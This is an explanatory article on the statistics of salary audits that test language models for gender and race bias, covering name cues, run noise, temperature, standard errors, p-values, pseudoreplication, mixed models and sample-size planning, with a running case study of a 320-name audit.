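# When a salary gap of a few percent in a language-model bias audit is evidence of bias

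## How a salary audit works and what its numbers mean

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a written request, called the prompt. Recruiters can ask such a model what salary to offer a candidate, and candidates can ask it what salary to request. A salary audit is an experiment that tests whether the answer changes with the person's gender or race. The auditor asks the model for a salary many times, changing only the cue, which is the part of the prompt that signals gender or race. The cue can be a first name, a pronoun or a direct statement.

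The prompt can be very short. Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, 2024) told the model that it was a hiring manager and that a candidate for a certain job had passed the initial screening. They instructed it to reply with only an annual salary in dollars. The candidate's first name appeared near the end of the prompt. Suppose an auditor sends this prompt for an accountant job with the name Todd and gets back $105,000, then sends it with the name Heather and gets back $104,000.

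That pair of answers shows very little. The model might return a different number for Todd on a second try, and Heather might get lower salaries than other women's names for reasons unrelated to gender. So the auditor repeats the exercise with many names and averages the answers for each group. The gap is the difference between the two averages, and dividing it by the average of the reference group (usually men, or White men) gives the percentage gap. For example, if men's names average $100,000 and women's names average $98,000, women's names get 2% less.

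Published gaps are often between one and five percent. Bias in the model could produce a gap that small, but so could chance, an unlucky choice of names or a quirk in the prompt's wording. Telling these causes apart mostly takes fairly elementary statistics.

### From résumés to prompts

*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) traces the audit method to the civil rights movement, when researchers sent pairs of testers to look for housing or work. The two testers looked and behaved as alike as possible but differed in a trait such as race, so a difference in how landlords or employers treated them pointed to discrimination.

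For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the same kind of test on paper, answering help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. They gave each résumé either a very White-sounding or a very African American-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. According to J-PAL, a research centre for field experiments on poverty, they sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 ads. Résumés with White names drew 50% more callbacks. *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that applicants with White names needed to send about ten résumés to get one callback, compared with about fifteen for applicants with African American names.

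The argument depends on assigning names to résumés at random, so that nothing else about the résumés differs systematically between the groups. An employer would notice identical résumés, but an auditor can give a language model the same text under every name, which makes the comparison even cleaner.

Some earlier audits of language models asked yes-or-no questions, which can miss differences in treatment too small to change the answer. Salinas and colleagues instead asked for numbers, including an initial salary offer for a security guard, a software developer and a lawyer. They used 40 names and 42 prompts and repeated each combination 100 times, which gave them 168,000 answers.

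They relied on names because GPT-4 often refused to answer when the prompt stated a person's race. But a name audit measures the effect of names, which only correlate with race and gender. So they read their results as possible evidence of what US law calls disparate impact, in which a practice harms one group more than others without a sound justification. A name audit cannot directly support a claim of disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating people differently because of race or gender.

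### Why the same prompt gives different salaries

A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable one.

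A model that answers 95,000 may answer 90,000 when given the same prompt again. An auditor who asks only once per name cannot tell this variation, called run noise, from a real difference between names.

Setting the temperature to zero removes less of the random variation between answers than one would expect. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The texts differed because a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch varies with traffic. A different batch size can change the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers, which alters the sums very slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that slight change can swap their ranking, and the rest of the text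 may then differ too. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then split between giving the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York and giving it as New York City.

A salary given without reasoning is only a few tokens long, so it probably varies less than a page of biography does. The number can vary far more if the model writes out its reasoning first.

Some current models don't let the auditor set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that a request that sets it can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026. In a reply under *Request for Compatibility Matrix* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user lists that company's reasoning models as generally not accepting such settings either. The auditor can still measure the run noise, which is how much a model's answers change when the prompt stays the same. Young and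 Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, treat this as something any audit must do before reading a difference between groups as bias.

### A running case: 320 names and 28 occupations

The audit by Nghiem and colleagues is a good running example because they used many names and reported detailed results. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Both models are long out of date, so the results don't describe current models, but auditors still use the design.

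Nghiem and colleagues chose 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups: White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. They drew the names from voter registration files and mortgage records, and kept only those whose bearers have at least a 0.8 probability of belonging to the intended racial group. The list includes Tanner and Heather, Darius and Latoya, Diego and Marisol, and Sanjay and Thao.

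They then asked for salaries in 28 occupations, in two versions of the experiment. In the simpler version, the model saw only the occupation and the name. They set the temperature to zero but still ran each prompt twice and averaged the two answers, to allow for variation. Counting the repeats, this came to 17,920 prompts per model.

In the fuller version, the model also saw a short biography. For each occupation, the researchers drew ten biographies of men and ten of women from a collection of web texts. They had another model, GPT-4o, replace the names with a placeholder and the pronouns with "they", and checked all 560 texts by hand. They paired each of the 320 names with every biography, which made 716,800 prompts over two models and two runs. Any two candidates with the same biography have identical qualifications, so a consistent difference between their salaries must come from the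 name.

Their main results come from this fuller version. Average salaries differed by up to 1.8% between women's and men's names, and by up to 5% between groups defined by both race and gender. But the same paper also reports much larger numbers.

| Size of the gap | What it compares | Biography in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.8% | Women's names against men's names | Yes |
| up to 5% | The eight race-gender groups against one another | Yes |
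| 8.0% more | Hispanic women against White men, for rappers, GPT-3.5 | Yes |
| 10.24% less | Black women against the average candidate, for surgeons, Llama 3 | No |
| 13.29% more | White men against the average candidate, for surgeons, Llama 3 | No |

The figures are consistent because they average over different things. The 5% matches a comparison in which the researchers pooled all the occupations and the best-paid and worst-paid groups never differed by more than 5%. Pooling lets high and low results cancel out. The 8.0% is a single cell in a results table, comparing one group with White men for one occupation and one model. It amounts to about $6,200 on a salary of $77,722 and favours women, against the general direction of the results.

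The size of a gap also depends on the reference group. The two surgeon figures are relative to the average of all candidates. Compared directly with White men, Black women got about 21% less, a much larger gap than 10.24%, although both figures describe the same salaries.

To interpret an "up to" figure, a reader needs to know which estimates it is the largest of, what the auditor averaged to get them, and which group the comparison uses as its reference. The number of estimates also matters, because the largest of several hundred noisy estimates tends to be large partly by luck. In this paper, even the full list has gaps, because the researchers left blank the cells that did not pass their statistical test.

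Audits of newer models still find differences. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four models for advice on salary negotiations and signalled gender through first names and pronouns. With 20,000 queries per model, all four recommended higher targets for men, from $1,594 more on Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 more on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for identical résumés, some models recommended around 89 cents for women, presumably for every dollar recommended for men. The same models rated the women as more qualified. Gaps of a few percent are common, but this kind of audit can also find larger ones.

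### Standard errors and confidence intervals

All these figures are estimates. If the auditor had picked other names or run the prompts on another day, the gap would have been somewhat different. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless sampling would give.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. An auditor tests one occupation with 50 men's names and 50 women's names. The men's names average $75,000 and the women's $73,500, so the gap is $1,500, or 2%. Within each group the names differ among themselves, and their standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a single name from its group's average) is $5,000. The standard error of the gap is

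√(5,000²/50 + 5,000²/50) = $1,000.

The observed gap is 1.5 times its standard error. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from −$460 to $3,460. If auditors repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true gap. This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no gap, and equally compatible with a gap of $3,000, twice the observed one.

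Suppose the auditor uses 200 names per group, and the averages and the spread stay the same. Four times as many names cut the standard error in half, to $500. The gap is still $1,500, but the interval around it shrinks to between $520 and $2,480 and no longer includes zero.

The same calculation works on a published result. In the first of their two studies, Born and colleagues stated the candidate's gender openly and ran 6,000 queries. Men got $2,408 more on average, with a standard error of $159. Multiplying $159 by 1.96 gives about $312, and $2,408 plus or minus $312 matches their reported interval of $2,097 to $2,720 to within a dollar. The gap is about fifteen standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The interval applies only to prompts like theirs, about three occupations and candidates aged 35 or 45. Another occupation could give a different gap, even though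 the interval is narrow.

### The p-value and the 5% threshold

Most audits also report a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference between the groups. The assumption of no true difference is called the null hypothesis. In the invented example with 50 names per group, a gap of at least 1.5 standard errors in either direction would occur by chance about 13% of the time, so p is 0.13. With 200 names per group, the same $1,500 gap is three standard errors, and p falls to about 0.003.

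Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and Nghiem and colleagues used this threshold throughout. When no true gap exists, a sound test will give a significant result about 5% of the time. The 5% figure is only a convention. Results with p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 are nearly the same evidence, though only the first would count as a finding.

*The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose* (2017), guidance from the American Statistical Association, describes the p-value as a measure of how badly the data fit the null hypothesis, provided that the other assumptions behind the calculation hold. The calculation above, for example, assumed 50 separate names per group. If an auditor asked about one name 50 times and put those answers into the same formula, the resulting standard error and p-value would be misleading as evidence about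 women's names in general.

The statement also warns against the most common misreading, which is to take the p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 97% chance that the model is biased. Suppose auditors test 1,000 models, of which 100 have a true gap, and the tests detect 80 of those. Of the 900 models without a gap, 5%, or 45, also produce a significant result. So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are false alarms, even though every auditor used the 5% threshold correctly. The probability that a significant gap is real depends on how common real gaps are and how good the test is at finding them, and the p-value does not measure either of these.

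A p-value also does not give the size of a gap. The invented audit produced p-values of 0.13 and then 0.003 for the same $1,500 gap. Born and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for all four of their models, even though the largest gap is about ten times the smallest.

### Three questions about a gap

Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values can reliably show whether a gap is more than noise if the auditor has counted the observations properly and allowed for the number of tests. The calculation is short for one occupation and one pair of groups. Nghiem and colleagues had 28 occupations, eight groups and two models, and with that many comparisons, some gaps will look significant by chance.

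A salary gap may come from the particular names or prompt wording rather than from the group. An auditor who sent a prompt 10,000 times with Heather and 10,000 times with Todd could be certain of a difference between those two names. But Young and Matthews point out that with one name per group, nobody can separate the effect of the group from the oddities of the name. Using several names per group helps but does not remove the problem, because names also hint at age, race and social class, as Born and colleagues concede about their own list. A gap that appears under one phrasing of the prompt and vanishes under another raises a similar doubt.

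Suppose an audit finds a gap of $300 on a salary of $75,000, with a standard error of $50. The gap is six standard errors from zero, but it is only 0.4% of pay, and some readers would consider that too small to matter. Born and colleagues would object that small differences in starting salary grow through percentage raises, and that a slight tilt in the advice adds up over millions of conversations. This disagreement is about consequences, so a smaller p-value would not settle it. In contrast, a gap of $6,000 with a standard error of $4,000 would matter a great deal to the person who lost the money, but it is only one and a half standard errors from zero and could easily be noise.

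## Deciding what counts as one observation

An auditor who counts the observations wrongly also gets the standard error wrong, and the easiest mistake is to count queries.

The table below compares four ways of spending 1,000 queries on each of two groups. It assumes that long-run average salaries vary between names signaling the same group with a standard deviation of 2%, and that answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 8%, both as percentages of the average salary. The naive standard error comes from applying the ordinary formula to all 1,000 answers per group. The last column shows the share of audits using this standard error that would find a significant gap at the 5% threshold when no true gap exists.

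| Names per group | Repeats per name | Correct standard error | Naive standard error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.37% | 0.37% | 5% |
| 40 | 25 | 0.57% | 0.37% | 21% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.96% | 0.37% | 45% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.85% | 0.36% | 81% |

The naive figure hardly changes from row to row because its formula uses only the number of answers and their spread, while the correct figure rises almost eightfold. With ten names per group, 1,000 answers give about as much information as 147 answers that each use a different name. Counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many things is called pseudoreplication. It is an easy mistake to make with a language model because repeated answers can be collected at so little expense.

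### Splitting the variance of a gap

A short formula gives the correct standard errors. It uses variances (squared standard deviations) because the variances of independent sources of noise add up.

Each answer consists of the group's average, the name's own deviation from that average, and run noise. Averaging K repeats of a prompt divides the run variance by K. It does nothing to the name's deviation, since every repeat contains the same one. Averaging over N names then divides both parts by N. The gap is a difference between two such averages, one for each group, which doubles the variance:

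variance of the gap = 2 × (name variance + run variance / K) / N

With the assumed figures, 40 names per group and two repeats per name, the variance of the estimated gap is 2 × (2² + 8²/2) / 40 = 1.8. The standard error is the square root of that, 1.34%, so the 95% margin is about 2.6% in either direction. An audit of this size would usually miss a true gap of 2%.

Ten repeats per name lower the standard error to 0.72%, and a hundred lower it to 0.48%. More repeats can't bring it below 0.45%, because only adding names reduces the error that comes from variation between names. An auditor planning the sample size therefore has to weigh more repeats against more names.

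*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same split for ordinary tests of language models, with test questions in place of names. In one example, the answers are either right or wrong and the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Asking every question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

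The auditor can estimate both parts from the audit's data. The spread among repeats of the same prompt gives the run variance. The variance of the names' averages is the name variance plus the run variance divided by K, so subtracting the run variance divided by K leaves the name variance. In the example with 40 names and two repeats, the names' averages would have a standard deviation of 6%, or a variance of 36. Of this, 32 is run noise and 4 is variation between names.

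Calculating the standard error of the gap doesn't require this subtraction. Putting the 6% into the ordinary formula with 40 observations per group gives √(6²/40 + 6²/40) = 1.34%, the same as before. The ordinary formula works as long as each observation is one name's average.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured two sources of variation on question-and-answer tests, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang calls the variation between answers to one question prediction noise, and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. When two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. Averaging several answers per question therefore made these comparisons much more precise.

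That result is probably too optimistic for a name audit. Data noise is small in Wang's comparisons partly because both models answer the same questions, so a hard question lowers both scores and its effect on the difference mostly cancels. The effects of individual names don't cancel this way, because Heather appears only among the women and Todd only among the men.

Wang also warns against judging a result by rerunning the test on the same questions, which reveals only the prediction noise. If an auditor runs a whole audit five times with the same 40 names per group and gets nearly the same gap each time, that shows the prediction noise is small, but a different list of names could still produce a different gap.

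Biographies and prompt wordings each add a term to the formula, equal to the variation they cause in the gap divided by the number of different biographies or wordings in the audit. If both groups get the same biographies, much of that variation cancels, because thirty years of experience in a surgeon's biography should raise the salary under any name. The biography term then reflects only how much the gap itself changes from one biography to another. With a single wording, the wording term is divided by one, so if the gap typically shifted by 1% of salary between wordings, the standard error could never fall below 1%, however many names the auditor used.

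### These names, or names like them

All this assumes that the auditor wants to draw conclusions beyond the names on the list. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the issue with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. One reports that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the other that it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but to justify it they need statistics that allow for differences among nouns.

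A salary auditor must choose whether to draw conclusions about only the names tested or about the groups those names represent. Suppose the auditor finds that Llama 3 offers less to Heather, Amy and Jill than to Todd, Scott and Luke. Concluding that it offers less to White women than to White men extends the claim from those six names to a much larger set, most of which the auditor never tried.

The argument comes from the psychology of language. Westfall and colleagues trace it to the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman, who made it more than fifty years before their paper. Herbert Clark's 1973 critique made it famous as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A fixed effect concerns only the particular items in the study, while a random effect treats those items as a sample from a larger population. The fallacy is to analyse words as fixed and then draw conclusions about language in general.

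Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this kind to measure the effect of the mistake. In extreme cases, tests that ignored one source of variation gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. With a 5% threshold, at least half of all tests of a non-existent effect would then come out positive. They also found that the corrected tests become very conservative when the words differ little from one another, so they miss more real effects.

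Social psychologists face this problem when they use photographs to represent groups. In a typical study, participants see pictures of particular Black and White people, and the researchers draw conclusions about reactions to race. A name audit uses names in a very similar way. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) showed in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* that ignoring the variation between pictures can seriously bias the results, and they proposed a statistical model that treats both participants and pictures as samples.

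When Westfall and colleagues reanalysed brain-imaging data with a model of this type, they found that the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% in most of the data sets. In their simulations, the inflation was worst with many participants and few stimuli, and absent when there was no variation between stimuli. The analogous audit has many repeats and few names, which an auditor with a modest budget can easily end up with.

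Sometimes only the particular names matter. An employer with 60 applicants may only want to know whether a model offers these 60 people different salaries because of their names. Name variation is then part of the answer, and only the run noise counts as error. Wolsiefer notes that when psychological tests using pictures or words as stimuli are analysed this way, the results may generalise to other participants only if they see the same stimuli. Similarly, the employer could draw conclusions about these applicants, but not about how the model treats women in general.

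This choice is central to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) guidance on AI testing. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, because the second comparison must also allow for the choice of questions. Likewise, a salary gap can be significant for 80 particular names but not for the groups they represent. NIST lets the evaluator choose the measure but wants the choice stated, which an audit report could do in one sentence.

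### Three ways to get the standard error right

The simplest method is to average all the answers for each name and treat each average as one observation. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, did this in an audit of 1.9 billion data points. They put the names of politicians, countries and companies into otherwise identical sentences and measured how a model's judgement of the sentence changed. They warn that with so many answers, almost any difference would look significant, so they averaged the scores for each politician, country or company before running any tests. About 784 million data points on politicians became 984 observations, one for each politician. Similarly, the 80,000 queries of Born and colleagues are not 80,000 independent observations about gender.

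A clustered standard error gives almost the same result without averaging first. Miller recommends it for tests in which questions come in groups, such as several questions about one reading passage. It adds a correction to the naive variance. To compute the correction, the analyst takes every pair of answers in the same cluster, multiplies their deviations from the overall average, sums the products, and divides by the square of the number of answers. The standard error grows if answers in a cluster tend to be high or low together, because most products are then positive, but stays about the same if the answers are unrelated, because the products roughly cancel. In a salary audit, each name is a cluster, and the auditor computes the standard error for each group of names and combines the two as usual.

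Miller compared naive and clustered standard errors on real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the naive standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one 1.34, about three times as large. On MGSM, which asks 250 maths questions in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it was 1.10. The size of the correction depends on how many answers share a cluster and how similar they are, so the factor of three from DROP is not a rule of thumb for salary audits.

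Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, cites Miller's threefold figure as an effect of asking the same question repeatedly, but Miller measured it on different questions about a shared passage. The software Chandrahas presents does handle repeated answers correctly. It repeatedly draws whole clusters at random and measures uncertainty by the spread of the results. In a salary audit, each name is a cluster, so the software would draw names and keep all the answers for each name together.

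The third method is a mixed model, a regression with both fixed and random effects. For an audit with names and biographies, it could take this form:

salary = overall average + group effect + name effect + biography effect + remaining noise

The group effect, which is the gap the auditor wants to estimate, is fixed. The name and biography effects are random, and they are crossed because every name appears with every biography. The software estimates the variation between names and between biographies, and accounts for both in the standard error of the gap. The auditor can also add a term that lets the gap differ between biographies, which matters for any conclusion about candidates in general.

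A mixed model takes more work and rests on more assumptions than averaging, but the estimated variances are useful in themselves. NIST's summary describes two tasks from a reasoning test, on both of which a set of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, performance was fairly consistent on each question but differed a lot between questions. On questions about the validity of arguments, the pattern was reversed. Two occupations in a salary audit could likewise show the same 2% gap but differ in where most of the variation comes from. More names would help if salaries varied mostly between names, and more repeats would help if they varied mostly between repeats of the same prompt.

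### What this means for the running case

Nghiem and colleagues used two analyses. In the version without biographies, they averaged the two answers for each name and compared the averages of men's and women's names with a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two means. This correctly treats each name as one observation, with 160 names per gender. They found significant gender gaps in 4 of 28 occupations for GPT-3.5 and in 12 for Llama 3.

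In the version with biographies, they fitted a mixed model with a fixed effect for gender, or for the combination of race and gender, and grouped the data by biography. As they describe it, the model has no term for names. Averaging the two runs leaves each race-gender group with 800 salaries per occupation, from 40 names with 20 biographies each. After allowing for the biographies, the analysis treats these as 800 separate pieces of evidence about the group. But if Llama 3 tends to offer Heather a little less whatever the biography, her 20 salaries all contain the same deviation.

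Leaving a name term out of the model matters more when salaries differ more between names. Assume that names within a group differ by 2% of salary, and that after allowing for names and biographies the salaries still vary by 4%. The correct standard error of a gap between two groups is then 0.49%, but a model without a name term gives 0.22%. A gap of 0.5% would look significant at more than two standard errors, when it is really about one. If names differ by only 0.5%, the correct standard error is 0.23% and the model gives 0.20%, so leaving out the name term makes little difference.

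One of the smallest gaps in the published table is for paralegals, where GPT-3.5 offered Hispanic men 0.2% less than White men, or about $133 on a salary of $66,431. This gap counts as significant, which requires a standard error of about 0.1% or less. With 40 names per group, the standard error can be that small only if offers to different names within a group typically differ by less than about 0.45%, or $300, even with no other noise. That could be true, since GPT-3.5 may give nearly every paralegal the same round figure. The published gaps can't show whether it is, but refitting the statistical model with a name term would.

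With a standard error of 0.49%, gaps of four or five percent would still be easy to distinguish from zero, but the table's many gaps below 1% are in doubt.

With biographies, significant gender gaps appear in 26 occupations across the two language models, far more than without them, although the average gap fell from 1.13% to 0.73% for GPT-3.5 and from 3.75% to 1.17% for Llama 3. Part of the increase in significant gaps may be sound, because an average over 20 biographies measures a name's effect more precisely than one short prompt does. But the number of salaries per gender also rose from 160 to 3,200 without any new names, and in a statistical model without a name term, the extra salaries count as new evidence.

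The analysis has a similar weakness with biographies. As described, it gives each biography its own salary level but assumes that the gap is the same in all of them. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* reports simulations in which a treatment's effect differs between clusters, which correspond to biographies here, and the analysis ignores that difference. False positive rates reached roughly 20% to 50%, even when the analysis allowed each cluster its own level. This weakness would not matter for a conclusion about only the 20 biographies in the audit.

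The same is true of names, but Nghiem and colleagues clearly want to draw conclusions about groups. They also picked most of their names at random from larger lists, so the names are a sample. A simple check would be to average each name's salaries over the 20 biographies and compare one group's 40 averages with another's. This works because every name appeared with the same biographies, and it would show which gaps remain statistically significant when each name counts only once.

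### Temperature zero and the second query

Half of the 716,800 prompts in the version with biographies were second runs. Nghiem and colleagues had set the temperature to zero, so the second runs probably added very little information.

A model can give different outputs to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at that setting gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. But different text need not mean a different result. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of a program per experiment at temperature zero. All of them were correct and differed only in things like variable names and comments.

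An answer that is only a salary should vary less between runs than a generated program does. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), small computational differences between runs are less likely to affect short answers, and they matter for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly at all for those near 0 or 1. Nghiem and colleagues also ran Llama 3 on their own two graphics cards, where other users' traffic could not affect the results.

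Averaging two identical answers changes neither the salary nor its standard error, so the second run did no harm. Counting the copies as separate observations would make the standard error about 29% too small.

Setting the temperature to zero would cut the standard error in the worked example from 1.34% to 0.45% with a single query per name, if it removed nearly all the run noise. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", because doing so can turn run noise into variation between questions, which repeated queries cannot reduce. It can also shift the average.

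Both problems can arise in a salary audit. Imagine a model that always answers either $100,000 or $105,000, with probabilities that depend on the name. At temperature one, a name with a 60% chance of the higher figure averages $103,000 over many repeats. At temperature zero, the same name gets $105,000 every time, and a name with a 40% chance gets $100,000 every time. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across names, the standard deviation between names rises from about $1,440 to $2,500. Temperature zero removes the noise between runs but triples the variance between names, as in Miller's example with true-or-false questions.

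Changing the temperature can change the gap even more. If a model chooses between two salaries $5,000 apart, and each man's name has a 52% chance of the higher one and each woman's name a 48% chance, the true gap at temperature one is $200. At temperature zero it is $5,000, because all the men get the higher salary and all the women the lower one. With chances of 70% and 60%, the gap would be $500 at temperature one and zero at temperature zero, where everyone gets the higher salary. Nghiem and colleagues report that the median salaries in their audit were almost identical for men and women, although the averages differed. A model that gives most candidates the same round figures and only some a different one could produce this result, but so could other patterns.

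Miller makes an exception for studies of the model at the new temperature. If a company runs its hiring software at temperature zero, an audit of that software should use temperature zero too, and a $5,000 gap there is real. But the result doesn't apply to people who use the model at a higher temperature.

Reading the model's probabilities directly is a better way to remove run noise. Elbouanani and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, but they computed the average score from the probabilities of all possible labels rather than using the label the model chose. This avoids the rounding. An auditor could do the same with salaries by weighting each figure by its probability, though this takes more work because a salary can take several tokens. The method also requires access to the probabilities, and Miller recommends it only for answers without written reasoning. Otherwise the auditor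 has to sample each prompt several times at the normal temperature and average the answers for each name.

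## Choosing how many names, prompts and repeats to collect

With 40 names per group and two repeats per name, the invented audit of the previous section had a standard error of 1.34%. Suppose the model offers women 2% less. Estimates will vary around 2%, and an estimate is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 2.63%. The probability that a test detects a true gap of a given size is called its power, and for a 2% gap this design's power is about 32%. About two-thirds of such audits would therefore report no significant difference, and the rest would overstate the gap, because only estimates above 2.63% are significant.

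Researchers usually aim for 80% power. In 80% of audits, the estimate is higher than the true gap minus 0.84 standard errors. For the estimate to pass the 1.96 mark that often, the true gap has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × standard error

For 40 names and two repeats, the minimum detectable gap is 3.8%. This figure is for planning, and a smaller observed gap can still be significant. An observed gap of 3% would be significant in this audit, but an auditor who expects a true gap of 3% should not count on detecting it. For 90% power, the multiplier is 3.24. Halving the minimum detectable gap takes four times as many names.

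### New names or more repeats

The earlier figures assumed that names within a group differ with a standard deviation of 2% of salary, and answers to the same prompt with one of 8%. With 40 names, ten repeats bring the minimum detectable gap down to 2.0%, and a hundred bring it down to 1.35%. No number of repeats brings it below 1.25%, so an auditor who wants to detect a gap of 1% needs more names. All of these designs would do it:

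| Names per group | Repeats per name | Queries per group and occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,067 | 1 | 1,067 |
| 398 | 3 | 1,194 |
| 164 | 10 | 1,640 |
| 100 | 27 | 2,700 |
| 70 | 138 | 9,660 |

With fewer than 63 names per group, a 1% gap is out of reach.

A repeat reduces only the run noise, while a query with a new name also reduces the error from name variation. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about tests that use a language model as a judge: at a fixed total budget, more items reduce the variance from differences between items, while ordinary noise between calls stays constant.

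Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how repeating questions affects error on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with a known answer key. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the same number of calls but asked new questions before repeating any.

Repeats make more sense if adding a name uses part of the budget, for example because a person has to check which group it signals. If adding a name uses as much of the budget as c queries, the most efficient number of repeats is √(c × run variance / name variance). With the assumed figures this is 4 × √c, which gives four repeats when c is 1 and about 13 when c is 10.

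The supply of names is more likely to limit the size of an audit than the price of queries. Querying a model once for each of 1,067 names per group, with two groups and 28 occupations, takes 59,752 queries. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, assumes an average of half a cent per query. At that price, the whole audit would cost about $300.

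### When the names run out

Researchers can probably find a thousand names per group for an audit of gender alone, but they may not for an audit of race and gender together. Lowering the 0.8 probability threshold that Nghiem and colleagues used would add names that signal the group weakly, which would probably shrink the gap. Very rare names have a similar problem, since the model may have no particular association with them.

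If the list contains every name that fits a stated definition, variation between names no longer counts as error, because the auditor has no other names to generalise to. If the list contains a random half of the qualifying names, half of the name variance still counts as error. If only 100 names per group qualify and the auditor uses them all, 11 repeats of each name would be enough to detect a 1% gap, compared with 27 if the 100 names were a small sample from a long list. The conclusion applies only to names that fit the definition, so the report has to state that definition.

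Otherwise, the auditor can replace exact repeats with new biographies and new wordings of the prompt, which average out run noise just as well and make the result less dependent on one text. In Messing's test, a plan that began varying the wording after using all 200 available questions kept improving. At larger budgets, it had half the error of a plan that kept to one wording.

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, found a larger effect in a bias audit. They asked eight models about 200 stereotypes using hundreds of prompt templates, then drew small simulated audits of 200 responses per model from the results. Audits that used a single template missed the average over all templates by 10.63 percentage points, compared with 1.86 for audits that picked templates and statements at random. Making sure every type of prompt was represented lowered the error only slightly, to 1.75.

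A salary audit would probably gain less. Gan and colleagues' templates differed in task and role as well as wording, so a single template could measure something quite different from the average. They also scored how often a model endorsed a stereotype, so a template that raises this rate shifts the score by the full amount. In a salary audit, wording that raises men's and women's salaries equally leaves the dollar gap unchanged.

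New wordings need to ask for the same thing in the same format. One of Messing's five wordings omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran on until the software cut them off. Messing excluded that wording. Counting the truncated answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

### Giving both groups the same text

Biographies usually affect salaries far more than names do. Suppose salaries within an occupation vary between biographies with a standard deviation of 15%, and the audit uses 20 biographies for men and a different 20 for women. The biographies alone then give the salary gap a standard error of √(2 × 15²/20) = 4.7%, so the audit could not reliably detect a gap below 13%.

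In a paired design, both groups get the same 20 biographies, so the biographies add error only to the extent that the gap varies between them. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2% across biographies, this variation adds a standard error of √(2²/20) = 0.45%. Pairing requires no extra queries.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang finds that the smallest significant difference between two typical models is about 11 percentage points if the analyst treats their scores as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers it to 8, and also averaging several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps because it reduces run noise, which pairing doesn't cancel since each answer is a separate draw.

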